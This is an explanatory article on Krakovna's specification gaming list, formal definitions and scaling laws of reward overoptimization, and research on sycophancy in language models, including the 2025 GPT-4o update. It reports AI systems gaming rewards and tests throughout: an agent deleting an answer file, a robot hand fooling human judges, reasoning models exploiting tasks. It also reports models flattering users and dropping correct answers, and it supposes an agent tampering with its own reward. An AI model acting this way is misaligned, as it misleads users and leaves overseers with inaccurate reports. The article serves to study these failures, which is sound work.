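# The specification gaming list and its influence on research into reward hacking and language models

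## The list of examples and the 2020 account of specification gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give this definition in *Specification gaming*, a post on the website of the AI company DeepMind. Their examples from outside computing are King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would become gold and then could not eat, and a student who copies a classmate's homework. In AI, the term mostly applies to systems that score highly in ways their designers did not intend. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher and the post's first author, has kept a public list of such cases since April 2018.

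Many researchers call specification gaming "reward hacking". Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat the two terms as synonyms in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes that Krakovna co-wrote. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that some writers reserve "reward hacking" for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation, including by a finished system.

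### Rewards, policies and human feedback

Many of the cases come from reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and error. A program called the agent acts in an environment such as a video game, and a reward function returns a number after each action. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to raise the total reward over time. This total is usually written r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A fitness function plays a similar role in evolutionary algorithms, which breed candidate solutions and keep the high scorers.

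Designers can rarely reward exactly what they want. In the dungeon game NetHack, winning is so rare that a reward for victory alone gives an agent nothing to learn from, so researchers commonly train on the game score. Dharna and colleagues recount that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. The score they trained on was a proxy reward. It stood in for the true reward, progress towards winning, which was what the designers wanted.

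Some goals are easier to recognize than to write down. For these, researchers show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the answers, then use its predictions as the reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when it is applied to a language model. The language model is the policy, and training pushes it towards replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is still a proxy, and it inherits the human judges' mistakes.

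### How the list came about

Before 2018 the cases were scattered across several lists. Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and the essayist Gwern Branwen had collected some. Joel Lehman and colleagues had gathered others from evolutionary computing, where researchers had previously shared such stories informally. In April 2018 Krakovna merged these lists into one spreadsheet, announced it in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, and invited readers to submit more examples through a form.

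The spreadsheet started with 30 entries. By the time Krakovna reviewed the project around the beginning of 2020, readers had contributed 20 more, and the DeepMind post that April gave a total of around 60. Krakovna estimated that the project had taken only about 10 hours because other people had done the hard work of finding and summarizing the cases. Krakovna attributed the list's popularity partly to its uniform format and partly to the fun of reading about AI systems that cheat.

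Krakovna's own work on the list was mostly editorial. She rewrote summaries and decided which examples belonged. An example has to be a clear hack, not just a poor or surprising solution. The 2018 announcement describes the category as "somewhat vague", and a few entries are borderline. In one, an agent made a key reappear in the game Montezuma's Revenge, which the entry notes may be an intended feature. Another covers Eurisko, a program that won a fleet-building competition two years running, in one case with a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships. It exploited a loophole in the rules, but a human player who did the same might have been praised for good play.

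A third party's April 2024 copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. Their sources run from 1983 to 2021, and 14 of them trace back to the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Simulated creatures, robots and video games are the most common subjects. Creatures bred for speed grew very tall and fell over. A program playing Tetris paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. A Roomba vacuum cleaner, penalized for triggering its bumper sensors, learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back.

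Only one entry in that copy concerns a language model. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues were fine-tuning a text generator on human preferences when a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that normally keeps the model close to its original way of writing, so the model produced fluent, obscene text. It is debatable whether this is a hack, since the model found no loophole and training worked as usual on a reward with the wrong sign. The copy has no case later than 2021, so it doesn't cover the years in which language models became a main subject of this research.

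People submitted cases they found striking, and Krakovna kept those that fitted. The list is therefore not a statistical sample, and the number of entries can't be used to estimate how often trained systems behave this way.

### Causes in the 2020 post

Krakovna and colleagues sorted the cases by what had gone wrong in the specification, which they took to include the training environment as well as the reward. The categories overlap, and Krakovna later described the post as an accessible introduction for machine learning researchers and said it was not meant as a principled breakdown.

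The best-known case is the boat race in CoastRunners, a racing game that also gives points for hitting targets along the course. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

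The post attributes this to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent on the way to a goal as well as at the end. The points were part of the game's own score, which researchers conventionally used as the reward in training. Nobody had added them to guide the agent, but they had the same effect as a badly designed shaping reward.

Shaping does not change the optimal policy if it is "potential-based". The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s) and gives the agent an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. When the discount factor γ is 1, these rewards add up to zero for an agent that returns to its starting state, so it gains nothing by going in circles. A bicycle agent on the list had a reward without this property. It gained reward for moving towards a goal point and lost none for moving away, and it learned to circle the goal. The boat likewise gained reward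 from its targets on every lap.

An incomplete description of the outcome can have the same result. In a 2017 experiment the task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking it. One reader asked why the agent had not put the red block upside down on the blue one, which would have raised the face further. Krakovna replied that the post's description was misleading, because the agent received a fixed shaping reward for grasping the block with its bottom face above about 3 cm. Extra height earned nothing, and flipping the block was the easy way to get the reward. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one.

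Human feedback avoids the need to write such conditions down, but it introduces other errors. In a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, people watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot hand and picked the one in which the hand looked closer to grasping a ball. They saw the scene from a single camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to hold the ball. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people estimate depth. A reward model can also fail in situations unlike those in its training data. In another case on the list, a robot had to push an object onto a marker, and a learned classifier was used to detect success. The robot moved its arm in a strange way, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 because its training data didn't include that kind of failure.

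In the post's last group of examples, agents exploit errors in simulators. A simulated robot that was supposed to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. According to the list's entry, one leg had clipped into the other, and the physics engine responded with forces that do not exist in nature. The post attributes the problem more to the designer's false assumptions about the simulator than to the bug.

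### Gaming the reward and tampering with it

In all of these cases, the specification itself stays unchanged. Outside a sealed simulation, an agent may be able to change it, because the reward function is stored on a computer and preferences are in people's heads, and the agent may be able to reach both. The post calls this problem reward tampering. Its example is an imagined traffic system that is supposed to satisfy its users. The system could earn a high reward by giving good directions, but it could also do so by nudging users towards destinations that are easier to reach, which would change the preferences that define success. In a more extreme version, a very advanced system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value.

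Krakovna's review had defined the terms differently. Reward gaming meant exploiting a wrongly designed reward function, as with the boat, and reward tampering meant exploiting one that was wrongly implemented or was part of the environment. By that definition, an agent playing the arcade game Q*bert was tampering when it triggered a bug that made the platforms blink and earned it close to a million points. The post, published a few months later, treats bugs as cases of mistaken assumptions and reserves "tampering" for interference with the objective. This narrower sense is more useful, since an agent that stumbles on a scoring bug has not changed how its score is computed.

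The review added that there were no real examples yet of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, probably because agents at the time had too few actions available. One entry on the list comes fairly close. GenProg, an evolutionary program for repairing software, had to produce output that matched a file of correct answers. It deleted the file and output nothing, so the comparison found no difference.

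The category a case falls into can even depend on how researchers fix it. Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from flawed environments and call the distinction "necessarily fuzzy". In one of their anecdotes, researchers trained agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run outside the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought well for them. The case counts as a flaw in the environment because the researchers fixed it by changing the area's boundary. If they had penalized the agents for leaving instead, it would have counted as a flaw in the reward.

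### Two perspectives and a prediction

Krakovna and colleagues argue that whether specification gaming is a failure depends on what one is trying to build. A researcher who uses Atari games to compare learning algorithms wants to know which one gets the most reward, so finding an unnoticed loophole is a sign of a strong algorithm. But a robot that exploits a loophole instead of stacking Lego blocks is useless to someone who needs the blocks stacked. In that case the fault lies in the reward design, and improving the algorithm will not fix it.

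The same inventiveness also produces results that people admire. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game decided by its 37th move. By convention, players made that type of move only on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. The post puts Move 37 and the flipped Lego block at opposite ends of one spectrum, though Krakovna and her co-authors acknowledge that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The list has the same problem, because it relies on Krakovna's judgement of what is a hack.

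The authors therefore predicted that exact specification would matter more as algorithms improve. A weak algorithm may end up closer to what the designer meant because it may never find the intricate solution that a slightly wrong specification allows, but a stronger one will find it.

Later work mostly bears this out. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes agents trained on nine faulty proxy rewards in four environments and then judged by the true reward. In some cases, behaviour changed suddenly as models got larger, and the true reward dropped. In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues built a NetHack agent whose task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It succeeded an unprecedented 40 percent of the time by staying on the first level and eating a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make every monster look like some other character. Eventually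 one looked like the Oracle, and the environment's check accepted it. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding the trick.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of language models, each made up of a model and a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. In every pair, the further-trained version gamed its tasks more often, by 32 to 170 percent. Part of the increase reflects greater ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them. Part may also come from the training itself, if it rewarded similar exploits, in which case a stronger search for solutions explains only some of the increase.

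Skill can also lead an agent away from a loophole. OpenAI researchers found that an agent in the building game Minecraft could earn the reward for an item by clicking on its recipe and closing the inventory before the game had made anything. The agent could not use this phantom item to craft better tools. A version of the agent with more specialized training on the opening minutes of human play did not exploit the loophole. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once an agent can make real tools and reach the larger rewards that depend on them, it loses more reward by taking the shortcut than it gains.

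## From examples to theory and measurement: defining reward hacking and measuring overoptimization

A list of cases shows that optimizing a proxy can go wrong, but not which proxies are safe or how far a given proxy can be optimized before it fails. Two papers addressed these questions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward changes as a language model's proxy score rises.

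Both papers use Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 post as a source of examples. Skalse and colleagues cite it as "an extensive list", and Gao and colleagues describe overoptimization as a "special case of specification gaming". Their mathematics comes from other sources, including the standard theory of reinforcement learning and earlier work on Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, and Keith Hoskin introduced the modern wording in 1996. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it. Separately from the list, Krakovna and Ramana Kumar contributed to this theoretical work in 2019 by classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's law.

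### A definition based on rankings

Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a relation between two reward functions. Let J₁(π) be the total discounted reward that a policy π earns on average under one of them, and J₂(π) its total under the other. The two are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

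A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, and unhackable otherwise. A change that leaves either reward the same does not count. The definition considers every pair of policies because researchers cannot reliably predict which ones a training run will pass through.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, and each clean room earns a fixed reward. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1], or one point per room, and the designer leaves out the kitchen, making the proxy [1, 1, 0]. This proxy is unhackable. To score higher on it, the robot must gain at least one point from the attic and bedroom. It can lose at most one point by neglecting the kitchen, so the true reward never falls.

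If the designer also leaves out the bedroom, the proxy becomes [1, 0, 0], which is hackable. Under this proxy, cleaning only the attic earns 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0, while the true rewards are 1 and 2, respectively.

Ignoring differences in importance can also be harmless or harmful, depending on the numbers. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen (2 points to 1) when their true value is lower (2.5 to 3).

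The safe cases depend on the robot never acting at random. Suppose instead that one policy randomly cleans the attic half of the time and does nothing otherwise, while another always cleans only the kitchen. On average, the first policy earns more than the second under the proxy [1, 1, 0] (0.5 versus 0) but less under the true reward (0.5 versus 1), so the proxy is now hackable.

### Why nearly all proxies are hackable

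Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes this result. If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set are equivalent on it. A reward function is trivial if it gives all the policies the same value, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order. Roughly speaking, an open set contains a policy and all the policies whose action probabilities are close enough to it. The theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions in which every state is reachable.

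An unhackable proxy must therefore either rank policies exactly as the true reward does or be constant. Potential-based shaping, for example, changes individual rewards but preserves the ranking.

The proof works because a policy's value is linear in its visit counts. The visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The value of the policy is

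J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Each policy is then a point in space, and policies with the same value under a given reward function lie on a flat surface.

Each of the two reward functions has a flat surface of equal value passing through any given policy in the open set. If the two surfaces differ, they cross, and between them are points where one reward is higher than at that policy and the other is lower. Because the set is open, some of these points belong to available policies, which makes the rewards hackable. The surfaces must therefore coincide if the rewards are unhackable. By linearity, all the other surfaces of equal value are parallel to them, so the rewards must rank all the policies in either the same order or opposite orders. Opposite orders would also make the rewards hackable, so unhackable rewards must rank the policies in the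 same order, which means they are equivalent.

The problem remains if we consider only policies within a small margin of the best proxy score, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because each of these sets contains an open set.

For finite sets of policies, however, by Theorem 2, if at least two policies have different visit counts, then for every reward function there is another that is non-trivial, unhackable with respect to it and not equivalent to it. Gradually changing the original reward function into its negative produces such a function along the way, because any two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking. At the first tie, the new reward function no longer distinguishes some policies, but it has not reversed the order of any pair.

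*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. A set of two policies shows why this is needed. A second reward function can keep their order, reverse it or make them tie, so it is equivalent, hackable or trivial, respectively. The correction is minor, and the paper rederives Theorem 1 as a special case of a wider theory. It also proves a similar result for inaccurate models of an environment, in which an agent can find policies that do better in the model but worse in reality. Several of the simulator cases on Krakovna's list are of this kind.

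Reinforcement learning usually adjusts action probabilities continuously, so Theorem 1 is generally the relevant result. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must prevent hacking by limiting the available policies, limiting optimization, or using methods that do not optimize a reward.

### Objections to the definition

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts policies that training would almost certainly never reach. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable with respect to broad human values because some conceivable policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, but a robot is very unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. The definition also treats a tiny loss of true reward the same as a disastrous one. They suggest ignoring small differences, or weighting pairs of policies by how likely training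 is to encounter them, and note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They count hacking in five of the nine settings in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call the definition "clearly too restrictive" and propose another. Theirs starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes reward functions that were never plausible, such as the negative of the true reward. The paper cites Krakovna's 2018 list as a catalogue of examples.

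One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, commutes get shorter as average speed rises. But when the researchers optimized for speed, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,000.

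Ties aside, a proxy that is hackable by this definition is also hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because the proxy and the true reward rank the base policy and the optimized policy in opposite orders. The converse is false, since a proxy can rank many policies wrongly and still lead to one that improves on the base policy. This makes the newer definition more useful for deciding whether to deploy a system, but what it counts as hacking depends on the base policy, and if that policy is bad enough, almost nothing counts.

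Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use a different threshold, the value that results if nobody deploys an agent. A robot that knocks over a vase may do worse than no robot, but this is hardly a catastrophe, so they add a lower reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. An outcome is more catastrophic the closer it comes to this lower point.

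### How Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization

None of these definitions predicts how quickly the true reward will fall. To study this in language models, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far optimization had moved a model from its starting point. For an initial policy π₀ and an optimized policy π, it is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the replies y that the optimized policy produces. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the optimized policy concentrates on replies that were rare under the initial policy. For example, if the optimized policy drops replies that made up 90% of the initial policy's probability and keeps the rest in their original proportions, the divergence is log 10, about 2.3.

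Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to optimize against a reward model. The language model writes n replies to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This selection leaves the model unchanged but produces a new policy, whose divergence from the original is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The researchers also studied reinforcement learning, which changes the model.

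Measuring the true reward would have required a large, expensive set of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). In each pair of replies, the one with the higher gold score counted as preferred. They generated 100,000 comparisons this way, set a tenth aside for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

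In both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the following formulas fitted the gold score, measured relative to the initial policy:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the reward model. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

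For best-of-n sampling, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). The gold score peaks there at α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a divergence of 6.25 and an n of about 1,400. At n = 60,000, the gold score falls to about 1.16. Halving β to 0.1 would double both the distance to the peak and its height.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, although it concerns one method and one family of models.

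Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms. In "regressional" Goodhart, the proxy equals the true reward plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward. But the true reward still rises, so this mechanism cannot explain why it falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to "extremal" Goodhart, in which optimization produces replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep giving them higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

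### Model size and the KL penalty

Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimization. For best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and for reinforcement learning α stayed nearly constant while β changed. More comparison data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

The size of the language model mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This seems to conflict with Krakovna and colleagues' prediction that more capable systems will exploit flaws that weaker ones miss. However, two sizes are not enough to establish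 a trend, and a larger model does not necessarily search harder for high scores. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, which is Manheim and Garrabrant's "adversarial" mechanism.

In RLHF, developers commonly keep the model close to its initial version by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

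Laidlaw and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty. In their RLHF experiment, the true reward was 16.4 for the base policy, 9.2 after training without a penalty and 16.8 after training with a KL penalty. The two results are compatible, since stopping early would also have prevented much of the drop. With a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which rises more steeply for replies that the base policy would rarely produce, the true reward reached 16.9, but the difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs.

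The choice of what to penalize mattered more in a simulation of insulin treatment. Penalizing differences between the policy's individual actions and those of the base policy gave no improvement over the base policy, because slightly smaller doses added up to very different glucose levels. Penalizing differences in how often the patient reached each state worked much better.

### What the gold model leaves out

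Gao and colleagues' experiment treats the gold model's preferences as correct by definition. It therefore measures the errors a reward model makes in learning from labels, but not errors in the labels themselves. Human judges can prefer a reply that only appears to meet their wishes, just as they preferred the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball, and they may also reward sycophancy. A reward model that learned such preferences perfectly would show no overoptimization in this experiment, even if the language model was misleading people.

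One of the paper's sample prompts, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how far the gold score can be from good judgement. With n = 10, the reply with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". With n = 100, it was a confused sentence about a tornado, which had a much lower gold score. With n = 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which had a higher gold score than "A sponge".

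### Later scaling laws

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on preference data. They trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare the results with summaries from the dataset. Quality rose and then fell as divergence increased, and some models performed best after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, like their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. Larger models were less prone to overoptimization in these experiments.

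Gao and colleagues had found no equally clean rule for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Their theoretical model treats the true reward of each possible reply as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A divergence limit of K caps the average gain at σ√(2K). The number of comparisons, M, also limits the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies and give no information about the others. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log N), so this second limit grows with √log M. The lower of the two limits applies.

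Developers should therefore increase the divergence limit in step with log M. A smaller limit wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. The returns to data diminish quickly. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the achievable gain by only about 41 percent. The law describes the best achievable gain but does not predict how steeply the true reward falls after the peak.

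To test the dependence on data, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0 percent for log M, 80 percent for √M, and 57 percent for M. The results for this proxy therefore barely distinguish the proposed √log M law from log M, although tests on the larger proxies favoured √log M. The labels again came from a gold model, and the experiments selected or reweighted existing replies without training a policy.

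More accurate reward models do not always produce better policies. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on test data would withstand optimization equally well. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared language models that judged pairs of stories, either immediately or after reasoning. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold model on a fixed set of stories. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, those that answered immediately produced better models, according to the gold model, in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict which kind of judge would provide better rewards, because the stories changed as the story-writing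 models learned.

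## Language models that game approval, feedback and coding tests

Gold reward models stand in for human judges, but developers who train chatbots on human feedback rely on real people and use their approval as a proxy for sound answers. People sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one, so a language model can raise its reward through sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

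Research on sycophancy did not grow out of Krakovna's list, although sycophancy resembles the cases on it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) cite Gao and colleagues on overoptimization, but neither the list nor the 2020 post. They took the term from a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra and a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who cite the 2020 post, later classified sycophancy as a form of specification gaming.

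### What human preferences rewarded

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The assistants praised a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When the researchers answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The assistants also repeated users' mistakes about who had written a famous poem, even though they could name the right poet when asked directly.

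To find out whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the crowdworkers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

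Here φᵢ is 1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they don't differ. The weight of the feature is αᵢ. If the replies don't differ in any feature, the probability is 50 percent. A difference in a single feature with a weight of 0.24 raises it to 56 percent, which is about the largest effect the researchers found.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. The model correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices in held-out data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. The 23 features therefore seem to capture much of what a reward model can learn from this dataset.

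The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on these data, had a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, then compared persuasive replies that endorsed the misconception with replies that corrected it. The reward model scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it included an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their errors came from failing to spot false arguments rather than from enjoying agreement.

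Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-n sampling with n up to 32 reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy the researchers measured. Biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Both were already present when that stage began, so human feedback was at most part of the cause.

A later analysis suggests that part is smaller. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying. They used a language model to judge the validity of users' claims and how far each reply agreed with them in three preference datasets. In hh-rlhf, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5 percent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points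 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. In hh-rlhf, the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. But the gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The effect of preference data seems to depend heavily on who judges and what the developer asks them to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three datasets, so optimization could still turn a small preference into a large one.

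The researchers ran such an experiment with automated judges, which increasingly replace human ones. A language model wrote grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some criteria rewarded agreement outright. Those for social harmony, for example, favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained copies of a small Llama model on criteria that emphasized each of 20 values, and other copies on criteria that emphasized its opposite. The first group agreed inappropriately more often than the second, by 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps and by 2.95 points after 1,000. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they were likely to favour sycophancy. When they tested 20 random values instead, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

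### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

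None of OpenAI's tests stopped the release. Its standard evaluations looked good but did not measure sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it was a poor check on the new reward because such trials rely on ratings, preferences and usage, which are close to what that reward encouraged. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. The company described its explanation as an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so the role of the ratings is plausible but unproven.

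An experiment suggests that rewarding models for user approval would also reward harmful sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were about 25 percent more convinced that they were in the right and about 10 percent less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies higher, trusted it more and were more eager to use it again.

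The same researchers found the behaviour in both commercial and open models. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose community had judged each poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51 percent of cases.

### Measuring sycophancy in newer models

Many tests of sycophancy challenge a model's answer and count how often the answer changes. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show that this number mixes several behaviours. They tested 11 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, in about 760,000 short conversations. Models sometimes change their answers without being challenged, so Huang and Zhang matched each conversation that included a challenge with one that didn't, and measured the challenge's effect as the difference between the two.

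On moral questions, how models ranked by their tendency to change their verdicts depended on how the user objected. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than without the challenge. When the user mildly questioned the verdict without offering another, the increase was only 4.7 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with an increase of 13.1 points under the confident objection and 21.7 points under the mild one. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of objection were almost uncorrelated. Claude Opus 5 changed its verdicts barely more often under either objection than without one.

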